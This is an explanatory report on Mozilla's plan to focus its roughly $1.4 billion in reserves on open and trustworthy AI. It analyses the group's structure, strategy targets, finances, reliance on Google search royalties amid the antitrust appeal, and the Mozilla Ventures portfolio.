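# Mozilla's plan to put $1.4 billion of reserves behind mission-driven AI

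## What Mozilla announced, and how the organisation is built

Mozilla is a group of nonprofits and companies best known for Firefox, a free web browser. It started in 1998 as a community of programmers writing open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and pass on. In 2003 its leaders founded a charity, the Mozilla Foundation, to guard "the open nature of the internet". Firefox later broke Microsoft's near-monopoly in browsers, and Mozilla's current slogan, "do for AI what we did for the web", refers to this.

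On 27 January 2026 Mozilla published its annual report, the *State of Mozilla*, and announced that it was focusing about $1.4 billion in reserves, along with its brand and community, on making AI more open and trustworthy. The announcement set a direction for the whole group, which its leaders had worked out in mid-2025. It did not create a $1.4 billion AI fund, although many headlines described it that way. Several organisations with separate boards and very different incomes have to carry out the plan.

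### A charity that owns companies

Unlike most charities, which rely on gifts, Mozilla gets its money mainly from a company it owns. Mozilla Corporation makes Firefox, pays tax like other businesses, and collects search royalties, which search engines (chiefly Google) pay to be offered in the browser. No outside shareholder has a claim on its profits. According to *What we’re building*, a chapter of Mozilla's January report, this structure lets a nonprofit parent hold the companies to the public interest and keeps whatever they earn available for the charity's work.

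The sums that reach the charity this way are modest. Muhlheim and Plohman, in *Financing an Open Internet*, an account of Mozilla's finances by its then chief financial and chief operating officers, reported that the Corporation and its sister companies paid the Foundation $18.6 million in royalties in 2023. Donations and grants brought in another $7.8 million. (The royalties that the companies pay their parent are separate from the search royalties that Google pays the Corporation, although Mozilla uses the same word for both.)

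Thunderbird, an email program with about 20 million monthly users, belongs to a second company, MZLA Technologies, and depends heavily on donations from its users. According to Mozilla's leadership page, Thunderbird has over $12 million in yearly revenue and more than 60 staff, up from $700,000 and a handful of contractors in 2017.

The newer parts date from 2022 onwards, when Mozilla began to expand into AI. Mozilla Ventures, a fund that buys small stakes in young companies, began with $35 million, all from Mozilla. Mozilla.ai, launched in March 2023 with a commitment of $30 million, builds open-source tools for AI developers. One of them, any-llm, gives programmers a single way to connect software to models from many providers. The Mozilla Data Collective runs a platform on which people and communities share data sets on their own terms. It was developed inside the Foundation alongside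 Common Voice, a collection of speech recorded by volunteers in more than 300 languages. The Collective now has its own chief executive and, since September 2026, $5 million in new funding. The Foundation itself gives grants and fellowships, campaigns on technology policy and holds an annual festival, MozFest.

Until June 2026 the Foundation owned these companies directly, as described in *Doing for AI what we did for the web*, the opening page of Mozilla's January report. Mozilla has since created a second charity, Mozilla.org, and moved the operating companies and the trademarks into it. The new charity began full operations in June, according to Morrison Foerster (2026), the law firm that advised on the change. Surman announced it in Mozilla's *The web is evolving. So are we*, comparing it to a "strategic endowment" that allocates funding, manages the brands and sets long-term strategy.

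Two nonprofits, the Foundation and Mozilla.org, now sit above the companies. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so whoever appoints most of its board controls it. Mozilla explains on its public wiki that the Foundation appoints the majority of Mozilla.org's directors and includes Mozilla.org in its consolidated accounts. Mozilla.org owns the companies, manages the group's assets and investments, and pays the Foundation an annual operating grant. The Foundation therefore has ultimate control of the group, though it relies on Mozilla.org for part of its budget. The extra layer probably makes little practical difference to the AI plan, since the people who now run Mozilla.org previously did the same job as a team inside the Foundation.

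Those people cannot simply give orders to the rest. Each organisation has its own board of directors, as Mozilla notes on the wiki's strategy page, and works with considerable independence. The centre influences the organisations mainly by deciding how much capital each one gets, based on the annual plans they submit.

### What Mozilla said in January 2026

The headlines come from a sentence in *Investing in a rebel alliance*, the report's chapter on finances. Mozilla wrote that it was "focusing our ~$1.4B in reserves, our brand and our people power" on shifting the balance of power in AI away from a handful of big companies. It gave no schedule and did not commit any share of the reserves to AI. Later on the same page, it assigned AI only about a fifth of its planned spending for 2026.

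News coverage used firmer verbs than Mozilla's own report. Slashdot's *Mozilla is Building an AI 'Rebel Alliance'* (2026), a short summary of CNBC's article, described Mozilla as "deploying roughly $1.4 billion in reserves" to fund startups. Jungco (2026) wrote in *Mozilla Invests $1.4B to Build an AI ‘Rebel Alliance’* that Mozilla planned to deploy the reserves in support of mission-driven AI projects, though she also reported the spending split. A Slashdot reader objected the same afternoon that Mozilla had made no such commitment and that the reserves were only money that could go towards such investments. The wording of Mozilla's report supports that objection.

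The "rebel alliance" is similarly loose, and nobody joins it or signs anything. Mozilla counts open-source developers, responsible technology startups and public-interest technologists among its members, along with anyone else "building AI that gives users agency, choice, and trust". The report's opening page adds fellows and philanthropists. Mozilla describes itself as one member among others and as an investor in its peers, with stakes in more than 50 companies. Surman had used the phrase in a post a few months earlier, applying it first to the volunteers who built Firefox.

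Mark Surman, who ran the Foundation for 15 years before becoming president of the whole group, explained the idea to CNBC on the day the report came out. According to Jungco's account of the interview, he conceded that Mozilla could not match OpenAI and Anthropic in spending and would have to take a long-term approach. He described the alternative to them as "a lot of small pieces that add up". According to Slashdot's summary, Surman wants Mozilla to be funding a "mainstream" open-source AI ecosystem for developers by 2028. Slashdot also describes the startups in the alliance as focused on AI safety, transparency and governance. In its own chapter, Mozilla wrote about openness, choice and trust but did not mention safety.

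### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Whether that goal is met depends on what "open-source AI" means. An AI language model consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights private, so everyone else has to use the model through the maker's service, at its prices and under its rules. The leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic are closed. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights so that anyone can download them and run the model.

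In the strict sense, open-source AI requires releasing the code, the weights, and enough information about the training data for an outsider to rebuild the model. Few prominent releases go that far. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey that Mozilla updates from time to time, examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the account of its data required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Stricter openness is possible, however. A Swiss public consortium released the weights, data and training code of a national model, as Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, points out in the survey's introduction.

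Mozilla usually uses "open" in the weaker sense. In the survey, the word means downloadable weights unless stated otherwise, and the open-source ecosystem Surman hopes for is best understood as open tools built around such models. Under the strict definition, the goal for 2028 would look remote, because the best-known models developers would build on do not qualify.

### The strategy behind the announcement

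Mozilla had already set out the plan half a year before January, in a portfolio strategy for 2026 to 2028 dated June 2025 (Mozilla, 2025), and made it public in November 2025 with Surman's post *Rewiring Mozilla*. Its leaders trace the plan to 2021. By their account, Mozilla spent 2022 and 2023 setting up new organisations, spent 2024 and 2025 hiring senior leaders and building a structure to fund the whole portfolio, and intends to ship products from 2026.

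In the alliance Mozilla proposes, it would supply money, some connecting tools and a well-known name, and others would do most of the building. The strategy does not include training a large model to compete with OpenAI's. To explain this approach, it cites a mission statement from Mozilla's early years, in which the founders hoped to act as a "switchboard" connecting thousands of contributors across the internet, and it states explicitly that Mozilla does not aim to be the main author of the software.

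Mozilla divides the work into three "pillars", the first of which is developer platforms. Mozilla thinks that open models lose customers mainly because they are awkward to use. *Owners, not renters*, its open-source AI strategy of January 2026, concedes that closed systems are winning for now because a developer can get a prototype running on them in minutes. Mozilla proposes a "middle layer" of software that makes models, data and tools fit together. It compares this layer to the Linux distributions of the 1990s, which packaged a free operating system so that ordinary users could install it. Mozilla.ai is to be the focal point, with further investments around it. Mozilla acknowledges in the strategy that it "has yet to become a player in its own right" in open-source AI.

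The second heading, consumer products, covers Firefox, Thunderbird and whatever replaces them. Mozilla expects people to reach the web increasingly through AI assistants, and admits that many people regard its two main products as outdated. It wants to modernise both and develop new AI products under their names. The motive is as much financial as mission-driven, because people who put their questions to chatbots search less, which reduces Mozilla's search royalties.

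The third pillar is public-interest AI, meaning technology that markets neglect, such as speech data for languages with few paying customers. Mozilla wants to build it with communities, philanthropists and governments outside the big technology centres, and it sees an opening because many governments want "sovereign" AI that they own and control. In *Mozilla President*, a June commentary for *Fortune*, Surman (2026) extended the idea of a rebel alliance to middle powers such as Canada and the EU. The pillar also has a legal function, because charitable programmes are central to Mozilla's tax-exempt status. Mozilla notes in its strategy that these programmes have to keep pace with its growing investment returns.

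Mozilla expects the three to support one another, with open developer tools becoming the parts from which it and others build consumer and public-interest products. The plan therefore depends on a supply of good open models that Mozilla does not control. The strategy lists this as a threat, saying it would be "obsolete / outflanked" if the big technology companies and Chinese developers stopped releasing open models and no public ones took their place. It also lists Mozilla's own weaknesses, including a small pool of AI talent and a mixed, slow record of turning ideas into results. It is franker than the January report, which has no comparable list.

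### The double bottom line and its targets

Mozilla judges each organisation on its mission and on its money, and calls this the double bottom line. Mozilla Ventures tried the approach out first, when choosing investments. The mission side refers to the Mozilla Manifesto, a statement of principles nearly 20 years old that covers matters such as privacy, open source and people's control over their own experience online. For 2026 to 2028 the strategy attaches these figures:

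| Measure | Target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Operating organisations with a flagship AI offering that advances the Manifesto | 100% | 40% |
| Products and programmes that openly document how they advance the Manifesto | All | 0% |
| Community of developers, fellows, supporters and other contributors | 10% growth a year | Not yet measured |
| Revenue from sources other than search | 20% growth a year | About $90 million (2025) |
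| Organisations with more than $25 million a year in outside revenue | At least three | One |
| Royalties and dividends paid to Mozilla.org | 10% growth a year | $24 million (2025) |

The bottom line consists of only two of the six, the flagship AI offerings and the growth in non-search revenue. Mozilla tracks the other four alongside them.

The flagship target is easier to meet than it sounds. An organisation counts towards it if it has one AI product that serves the Manifesto and some way of tracking its impact, however few people use the product. Mozilla counted five organisations in its portfolio in mid-2025, so a baseline of 40% would correspond to two of them. None of the six targets in the table measures progress towards the goal that Surman gave CNBC, so Mozilla could meet them all by 2028 while most developers still rent closed models.

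By January the mission target had also changed, from requiring Mozilla's organisations to build AI towards requiring them to offer a choice about it. In the November post, Surman wrote of 100% of Mozilla's organisations building AI. Under the updated framework in Mozilla's January report, all products are to offer either useful, trustworthy AI or "no AI at all". Mozilla's *Where we’re going, together*, the report's roadmap for 2026, promises Firefox users a way to switch off every AI feature, current and future. The financial half of the framework says only that revenue sources should diversify, and omits the 20% figure.

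Growth of 20% a year would raise Mozilla's revenue from sources other than search from $90 million in 2025 to $108 million in 2026, about $130 million in 2027 and about $156 million in 2028. The 2028 figure is less than a third of the roughly $498 million in search royalties that Mozilla reported in its audited accounts for 2024. If search income held steady at that level, the share of revenue from other sources would rise from about 15% in 2025 to about 24% in 2028. That would be progress, but hardly the "radical" diversification that Surman calls for in his post. If other revenue kept growing at 20% a year, it would not overtake search until 2035.

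Mozilla's search income may well fall. In its strategy, Mozilla writes that search is "collapsing" as people turn to generative AI, and it expects a sharp decline in search advertising. Meeting its diversification target for three years would add some $66 million to annual revenue, but a fall of about 13% in search royalties would cancel that gain, and a larger fall would leave Mozilla with less revenue than it started with.

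Mozilla counts the Corporation's other income (such as advertising), all of MZLA's revenue, and everything the Foundation receives apart from royalties as non-search revenue. Gifts from Thunderbird users and grants to the Foundation therefore count as diversification, just as sales do. Investment returns do not count, so gains on the reserves cannot help Mozilla reach the target.

The target of three organisations above $25 million looks harder. Mozilla Corporation is presumably the one that already qualifies. Thunderbird would have to roughly double its revenue of a little over $12 million. A third candidate is hard to name, because the Foundation received $7.8 million in donations and grants in 2023, and Mozilla.ai had no revenue when Muhlheim and Plohman wrote their account.

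## What the $1.4 billion consists of, and how much goes to AI

The $1.4 billion is the combined net worth of the Mozilla Foundation and its companies at the end of 2024. Most of it is in government securities, shares and investment funds. Mozilla's 2026 budget includes roughly $130 million for AI, about 9% of the reserves. If its income holds up, Mozilla can pay this without drawing on the reserves.

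### The balance sheet

Mozilla publishes consolidated accounts, which add together the Foundation and all its companies and cancel out payments between them. In the audited accounts for 2024, net assets came to $1,405.5 million:

| Item, end of 2024 | $ million | Share of net assets |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and cash equivalents | 241.8 | 17.2% |
| Government securities | 369.0 | 26.3% |
| Equities (company shares) | 217.2 | 15.5% |
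| "Alternatives" | 450.6 | 32.1% |
| Stakes in young technology companies and venture funds | 23.9 | 1.7% |
| Other investments | 28.7 | 2.0% |
| Everything else, less liabilities | 74.3 | 5.3% |
| Net assets | 1,405.5 | 100% |

Cash and investments come to about $1,331 million, which is a better measure of what Mozilla could spend. The remaining $74 million is the net value of other assets and liabilities, which Mozilla could not invest in startups. The Mozilla Foundation's *Independent Auditors’ Report and Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2023 lists such assets, including $78.3 million of deferred taxes (reductions in future tax bills), $55.3 million that customers and grant-makers had yet to pay, and $28.6 million of goodwill, an accounting entry for the premium paid when buying other companies. The group also owed $139.5 million, mostly for staff pay and suppliers' bills. Mozilla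 says it has "no debt", meaning that it has not borrowed.

"Alternatives" are investments other than ordinary shares and bonds, such as hedge funds and private equity. These funds often allow withdrawals only at set times, so Mozilla might need months to turn part of its largest holding into cash.

The $23.9 million of stakes in young companies is the item closest to what the headlines described. The stakes were worth $15.9 million at the end of 2022 and $21.2 million at the end of 2023, so they grew by $2.7 million in 2024, including any change in Mozilla's valuation of them. Even the full $35 million that Mozilla Ventures started with would be only 2.5% of net assets.

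Muhlheim and Plohman explain that before the end of 2022 Mozilla took a "purely defensive approach" and held only fixed-income securities that it could sell quickly. It then began to aim for a total return above inflation, while keeping enough money liquid to get through hard times and take up opportunities. During 2023 the group's cash fell from $513.8 million to $263.3 million and its investments rose from $631.1 million to $1,006.9 million. Mozilla made this move, the largest of its reserves in recent years, to earn better returns, three years before it announced that it was focusing the reserves on AI.

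At the end of 2023, donors had restricted the use of only $4.9 million of the group's net assets, and Mozilla could legally spend the rest on any purpose that served the Foundation's main objectives. Mozilla holds on to the money for commercial reasons.

These figures are almost two years old. The auditors signed the 2023 accounts on 9 December 2024, and on the same timetable the 2025 accounts would appear around the end of 2026.

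### The Foundation's own money

The Mozilla Foundation, the charity at the top of the group, holds only a small part of the group's wealth. Its annual tax return, Form 990, covers the Foundation alone. ProPublica's *Mozilla Foundation*, a page that collects these returns, lists net assets of $117.5 million at the end of 2024, about 8% of the total. The rest belonged to the companies, presumably mostly to Mozilla Corporation, which had earned most of it.

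The Foundation took in $37.2 million in 2024 and spent $41.2 million. Only $6.5 million of its revenue came from contributions, while $6.8 million came from investments and $23.9 million from "program services". The program services revenue seems to be largely royalties that the companies pay the Foundation, their parent. In 2023 it was $19.3 million, close to the $18.6 million in royalties that Muhlheim and Plohman reported for that year.

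The Libre News, a website that examined the 2023 figures, complained that articles about Mozilla's money usually treat the Foundation and its subsidiaries as one entity. The difference matters for the AI plan because the Foundation could not sustain grants on the scale that $1.4 billion suggests for long. Its total spending, including salaries and campaigns, is about 7% of the group's. The rest of the wealth is in a commercial business that has its own uses for it. Mozilla.org has managed the group's assets since June 2026, which puts the decision in one place but does not add to the money.

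### The 2026 budget and what counts as AI

Mozilla expected to spend about $650 million across the group in 2026. It assigned about 80% of that, or $520 million, to core products such as Firefox and Thunderbird, and about 20% to "expanding into trustworthy, open source AI". Mozilla does not give a dollar amount for AI, but 20% of the total is about $130 million.

Mozilla's AI spending includes products and features that give people access to AI they can trust, investments in startups and developer tools, and grants, fellowships and community programmes. Mozilla does not say how it divides the money among them. An AI feature inside Firefox could apparently count, in which case part of the AI budget would go to Mozilla Corporation's own engineers. Mozilla may therefore classify similar work as AI spending in some cases and as core product spending in others.

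A rough lower limit for the amount going to Mozilla's own products and tools is $54 million, or about two-fifths of the AI budget. This assumes that everything the Foundation spent in 2024 ($41 million) counted as AI grants and programmes, and that Mozilla Ventures invested its entire original $35 million in one year. Both assumptions are far too generous, so the true share is probably well over half, unless Mozilla has greatly enlarged its grants or its venture fund.

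In 2023 the group spent $328.1 million on salaries and benefits, two-thirds of all its expenses, and $6.4 million on grants and fellowships. Mozilla mostly employs people to make software, and an AI budget spent through the same organisations will mostly be used that way too.

It is also unclear how much of the $130 million is new, because Mozilla does not compare it with a figure for earlier years. The group was already paying for AI before the January announcement. Muhlheim and Plohman describe "significant investments" in generative AI products in 2023, including the purchase of Fakespot, a shopping application, and Mozilla committed $30 million to Mozilla.ai the same year. If Mozilla spent, say, $80 million on AI in 2025, the plan adds $50 million a year, but if it spent $120 million, the plan adds only $10 million.

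Some of the spending in Mozilla's budget may not reduce its reserves. When Mozilla pays a salary or a grant, its net assets fall. When it buys shares in a startup, it exchanges cash for another asset, so its net assets fall only if the shares later lose value. Mozilla's budgeted "expenditure" may include such purchases, whereas the expenses in its accounts exclude them. The venture investments are small enough that this changes the calculations below very little.

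### Why the reserves may hardly shrink

Mozilla built up its reserves by earning more from Firefox than it spent, and that surplus has now disappeared. The table combines the audited figures for three years, in millions of dollars:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royalties, chiefly from search | 510 | 495 | 498 |
| All income except investment returns | 603 | 582 | 585 |
| Expenses | 425 | 497 | 588 |
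| Surplus or deficit before investment returns | +178 | +85 | −3 |
| Interest and dividends | 9 | 47 | 95 |
| Net assets at year end | 1,198 | 1,336 | 1,406 |

Between 2022 and 2024, Mozilla's expenses rose by 38% while its non-investment income fell by 3%, leaving the two almost equal. Net assets still grew by about $70 million in 2024, after tax and other items, because Mozilla's investments earned $95 million in interest and dividends.

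If Mozilla spends the $650 million budgeted for 2026 and its income other than investment returns stays at the 2024 level of $585 million, that income will fall $65 million short. Interest and dividends of $95 million would cover the gap and leave $30 million, before tax and any change in the value of the investments. Mozilla could then carry out its AI plan for the year and end with about the same reserves it started with.

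The $30 million surplus is a thin margin, however. Interest and dividends equal to 7% of cash and investments, as in 2024, are high for a portfolio of this kind and may not recur. If they fell to the 2023 level of $47 million, the reserves would shrink by about $18 million in the year. A 10% fall in search royalties would cost $50 million and, with investment income at its 2024 level, would turn the surplus into a $20 million deficit. Together, the two declines would reduce the reserves by roughly $68 million, or 5% of net assets. A 10% fall in the value of the shares and alternative investments Mozilla holds would cost about as much, at $67 million. None of these losses would endanger Mozilla in a single year, but the size of the reserves depends more on Google and the markets than on the AI plan.

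Mozilla's January report makes its income look stronger than this. Among Mozilla's financial assets, it lists $658.5 million of "Firefox related income (2024)". Audited royalties, subscriptions and advertising for that year total about $565 million, including some revenue unrelated to Firefox. Mozilla does not explain the difference of about $93 million. It is close to the year's interest and dividends, so the larger figure may include returns on money that Firefox earned in the past. If so, the label is defensible but misleading, because a reader would take it to mean the browser's annual sales. The audited figure is safer for judging what Mozilla can afford.

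The report also gives inconsistent figures for Thunderbird, with about 20 million monthly users in the chapter on finances and "over 20 million daily users" elsewhere. The monthly figure is more plausible, since an email program's users rarely all open it every day.

### How the headlines misread the figure

Calling the $1.4 billion an AI fund confuses Mozilla's total reserves with what it spends on AI. At $130 million a year, AI spending would take almost eleven years to use up the reserves, even if all the money came from them and they earned nothing in the meantime.

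Some readers took the $1.4 billion figure at face value. One Slashdot commenter thought the investment could mean the end of Mozilla and called it "make or break". Another predicted that Mozilla would fold after "bleeding off the reserves". A third mistakenly assumed that Mozilla would invest other people's money, as venture firms normally do, but Mozilla was the only investor in its first venture fund. Another commenter quoted a passage from CNBC's article that described growing and investing in Firefox as Mozilla's biggest priority, which is consistent with the budget.

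Mozilla is partly responsible for the confusion, because it put the $1.4 billion in the same sentence as its aim for AI. Still, its claim to be "focusing" the reserves on AI has some basis. The reserves earned $95 million in interest and dividends in 2024, which would cover nearly three-quarters of the AI budget, so their earnings can support the plan as a university's endowment supports teaching. Surman's later description of Mozilla.org as a "strategic endowment" fits the figures much better than "deploying" did. But an institution with an endowment normally has a reasonably secure main income.

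### Why Mozilla needs the reserves: one customer

A single customer, almost certainly Google, supplied 86% of Mozilla's revenue from contracts in 2024. Google is the default search engine in Firefox. Its share would be roughly $486 million of about $565 million in contract revenue, nearly as much as all of Mozilla's royalties.

If that money stopped, Mozilla would keep about $99 million of yearly income from other sources, apart from investment returns. At 2024 levels of spending it would be short by $489 million a year. Its cash and investments would cover the gap for 2.7 years, and its entire net assets, if it could turn them all into cash, for 2.9. The figures are sensitive to what else one assumes:

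| Assumptions | Yearly shortfall | How long $1,331 million lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 spending, nothing replaces Google's payments | $489 million | 2.7 years |
| 2026 budget, nothing replaces them | $551 million | 2.4 years |
| 2026 budget without the AI fifth, nothing replaces them | $421 million | 3.2 years |
| 2026 budget, another search engine pays half as much | $308 million | 4.3 years |

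These estimates assume that Mozilla's other income holds steady, that it can sell its investments at book value, and that the investments earn nothing while they last. With returns like those of 2024, the reserves would last about three years in the first case. The main unrealistic assumption is that Mozilla would keep spending as before. In practice, it would start laying off staff within months, and the reserves would pay for orderly cuts and a search for new income.

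If Mozilla lost its revenue from Google, cancelling the whole AI programme would make its reserves last only about nine months longer. That could not save the group, because Firefox and the other core products account for most of its costs. By the same calculation, each extra $100 million that Mozilla took from the reserves for AI would make them run out a little over two months sooner.

To keep enough in reserve to cover two years of spending at the 2026 level, Mozilla would need about $1.1 billion, which leaves some $230 million free. If it kept enough for one year, it could release about $780 million. Muhlheim and Plohman write only of "sufficient liquid reserves" and give no minimum, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the $1.4 billion Mozilla regards as spare. It could clearly afford more than it has budgeted, but it could not put the whole sum into AI without giving up its protection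 against losing its main customer.

### The antitrust case against Google

Google's payments to Mozilla are at risk largely because of an American court case. In 2020 the US Department of Justice and a group of states sued Google over the agreements that made it the default search engine in Firefox, Apple's Safari browser and Android phones. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in the text advertisements shown alongside search results. Fortune (2024) predicted that critics of the decision would point to its "potentially devastating impact" on Mozilla. It also expected others to reply that Mozilla had done too little with Google's money to make Firefox distinctive, or could sell the default to another search engine such as Microsoft's Bing.

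The government then asked for a ban on nearly all of Google's payments for search distribution. In *United States v. Google LLC*, Mehta (2025) refused the ban on 2 September 2025, though he thought the arguments for it were "sound". Google had paid its distributors more than $26 billion in 2021, which gave them a strong reason never to try a competitor. Mozilla's 2022 royalties from all search engines equalled about 2% of that sum.

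Mehta objected that a ban might hurt the distributors and help Google. A browser maker could keep Google as the default and receive nothing, which would let Google keep the traffic and save the money. Or it could take payment from a weaker search engine. It would then probably earn less than before, because many users would switch back to Google and rivals who no longer had to outbid Google would offer less. Mehta listed the loss of competition and innovation from small browser developers as one possible result. He called the risk "far from small", but did not claim to know that this would happen.

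Mehta also found a payment ban less necessary than it had seemed a year earlier, because generative AI companies now had the money and technology to challenge Google in search. The rise of chatbots thus helped persuade him to leave Mozilla's search income in place, although chatbots could also draw its users away from search.

The ruling still changes the terms of that income. Google may not make its payments conditional on a partner keeping Google's search engine for more than one year, or forbid the partner to offer rival search engines, browsers or AI products. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, an agreement that makes Google the default must end after a year and cannot renew automatically. A browser maker must also be free to promote other search engines and to choose a different default for private browsing. Mozilla could now sell space in Firefox to AI companies, but it may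 have to renegotiate most of its revenue every year, which is a poor basis for investments that take five or ten years to pay off.

The judgment runs for six years, and Mehta wrote that he was prepared to revisit a payment ban if his other remedies did not substantially restore competition. Mozilla's income would therefore be at some risk even if nobody had appealed.

Both sides have appealed. Google gave notice in January 2026 that it would appeal the finding that it had an illegal monopoly, and asked for the ruling to be put on hold, according to Bloomberg's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026). The Justice Department and the states appealed against the remedies in February, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). Google's opening brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap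 Search Monopoly Verdict*, used Mozilla as evidence in its favour, arguing that Apple and Mozilla "sensibly chose" its search engine because it was the best for their users and earned them the most.

The government's appeal is the one that matters for Mozilla. In July, according to MLex's *US DOJ, states argue appeal of Google Search ruling* (2026), the Justice Department and the states argued that Mehta had made a legal error by rejecting the payment ban without determining whether restoring competition required one. They want the appeals court to make him consider harsher remedies. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), an advocacy group, went further in a brief filed on 4 August and asked the court to send the case back with instructions to prohibit payment for default placement. Its reasoning, that Mehta had condemned these payments when he found Google liable and then let them continue,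 is hard to dismiss. In October, state enforcers argued that without a ban Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*.

Mozilla filed its own brief in August, asking the court to uphold the refusal. It warned that it might have to "exit the browser and browser engine markets" if the payments ended, according to MediaPost's *Tougher Google Antitrust Penalties Threaten Firefox, Mozilla Warns* (2026). A browser engine is the software that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen, and Firefox is built on Mozilla's own. Mozilla cited its own research suggesting that its revenue would fall sharply with Bing as the default search engine, according to TechCentral.ie's *Mozilla says stricter antitrust measures against Google ‘threaten Firefox’*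 (2026). It also stressed that it supported neither party in the wider case.

Mozilla has an obvious interest in this argument, and the research about Bing is its own. But Mehta, who had no such interest, expected much the same effect after hearing evidence from all sides. Judging by its balance sheet, Mozilla could pay for Firefox for at least two years without a search deal, so any exit would probably be slow. The case is also awkward for Mozilla, which is asking a court to protect payments from one of the largest AI companies. Those payments are the main source of the money it hopes to use to make AI less dependent on companies of that size.

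A defeat for Mozilla on appeal would probably not stop the payments at once. If the appeals court accepted the Justice Department's argument, the case would go back to Mehta, who would have to decide again whether a ban was necessary. Google and the department have jointly asked the court for priority, which could bring oral argument as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A decision is therefore likely in 2027, and Mozilla will probably have to settle next year's AI budget before it knows whether Google, its largest customer, will be allowed to keep paying.

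## Mozilla Ventures: how the fund chooses and what it holds

Mozilla Ventures is the part of the plan closest to what the headlines described, but it is also one of the smaller parts. Since 2022 it has invested in more than 55 companies, roughly half or more of which work on AI. The average investment is probably around half a million dollars. Stakes of that size let Mozilla see what young companies are doing but give it very little control over them.

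### How the fund chooses companies

Mozilla announced the fund in Lisbon on 2 November 2022, with "an initial $35 million" for companies that protect privacy, decentralise digital power and build more trustworthy AI (Mozilla, 2022). The companies also needed a good chance of commercial success. The fund planned to invest between the seed stage, when a company has little or no revenue, and Series A, usually its first large round of investment. It now tends to start earlier, and describes its typical investments as seed and pre-seed, when a company may consist of its founders and a prototype. It invests worldwide and occasionally backs an older company whose mission fits especially well.

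Two partners run the fund. Mohamed Nanabhay, the managing partner, was deputy head of a fund that invests in independent news organisations, and once sat on the Mozilla Foundation's board. Adam Mullinax came from a $50 million early-stage fund with roots at MIT. Mozilla says a three-member board oversees them: Surman; Amy Keating, the group's chief operating officer; and Bob Lisbonne, a former venture capitalist and longtime Mozilla director. The partners presumably pick the companies, although Mozilla does not explain which investments need the board's approval. FINTRX's *Mozilla Ventures Management, PBC*, an entry in a directory of investment advisers, lists Surman as president of the fund's management company. That company is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit.

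The partners use the Mozilla Manifesto when screening companies. At the fund's launch, Mozilla asked that a startup's product advance "one or more" of the Manifesto's values. It also wanted founders who shared those values and fellow investors who were sympathetic to them. Mozilla's portfolio strategy describes the Manifesto as a formal part of decisions throughout "Fund I", the original fund.

This test is broad, since a company can pass by serving only one value and does not have to publish any code. The first three investments were heylogin, which sells password management to businesses; Block Party, which offered people a way to filter online harassment; and Secure AI Labs, which protects patients' data in medical research. All three are easy to defend under the Manifesto, but none was an obvious step towards open-source AI.

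Once the fund has chosen a company, it can ask the founders to sign a side letter, a private agreement between a company and one of its investors that is separate from the main share contract. Mozilla calls its letters "a lightweight tool for aligning with founders" and does not appear to have published their terms. Investors often use side letters to secure regular financial reports or the right to join later funding rounds, and a mission-minded investor can add a promise to follow certain principles or report on social impact. "Lightweight" suggests that Mozilla's letters contain promises of this sort, and probably not a veto over what the company does.

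Mozilla allows each fund 10 to 12 years to replenish its reserves and, ideally, add to them. A venture fund makes most of its money when one of its startups is bought by a larger company or lists on a stock exchange, and either can take a decade. The first fund so has until 2032 to 2034, well after the 2028 date for Surman's mainstream open-source ecosystem. Under the strategy, the fund also has goals that have little to do with returns. It is meant to establish Mozilla as a credible investor, spot trends and talent early, and build a community of founders. Small investments serve these goals nearly as well as large ones, which helps to explain why such a small fund holds so many companies.

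### What the fund holds

Nanabhay, in *Backing bold ideas*, counted over 45 companies two years after the launch. The fund added ten in 2025, according to Mozilla, and by January 2026 the total had passed 55, as Storyboard18 reported. Mozilla and the fund name 38 of their companies in the strategy, the January report, the fund's blog and Mozilla Festival's *Mozilla Ventures Startups*. Of those 38, 28 make AI products or tools for people who build or supervise AI:

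| What they do | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, testing and security of AI | Credo AI, Fiddler AI, Holistic AI, Trail, Armilla AI, Themis AI, Vera, Galtea, Javelin | 9 |
| Tools and infrastructure for developers | Hugging Face, Oumi, Union, Jozu, Probabl, Transformer Lab, Plastic Labs, Era | 8 |
| Model building and research | Lelapa AI, Nous Research, Answer.AI, Adaption | 4 |
| Privacy and data | Flower AI, Secure AI Labs, Roseman | 3 |
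| Checking online content | Truepic, Musubi | 2 |
| Applications | Pindo, Skej | 2 |

The boundaries are rough. Nanabhay, for example, counts Flower among the AI laboratories and Trail among the companies that supply technical infrastructure. Most of the other ten named companies, including Block Party, heylogin, Sendmarc, Germ Network, Filament, Rodeo and Blue Fever, work on security, messaging and social life online. Koodos could belong to either group. Mozilla's January report lists it with the AI startups, while Mozilla Ventures' festival panel *Building Better Social* presented it as a company for "Healthy Communities". Grasp and Illusion of Life are harder to classify.

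AI companies thus make up about three-quarters of the named portfolio companies. Their share of the whole portfolio is probably lower, because Mozilla now has a strong incentive to advertise its AI holdings. But even if none of the unnamed companies worked on AI, the share would be about half.

Open-source AI is a much smaller part of the fund. In mid-2025 Mozilla counted "10+ open source AI companies" in it, which would be around a fifth of the present total. The largest group in the table helps organisations supervise AI from any source. Fiddler monitors and explains the behaviour of AI systems, Holistic AI assesses their risks, and Armilla sells insurance for them. A bank could use such services to monitor a closed model from OpenAI as easily as an open one. These companies serve the "trustworthy" half of Mozilla's aim, but they do little to move customers away from closed models and may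 make those models easier to adopt.

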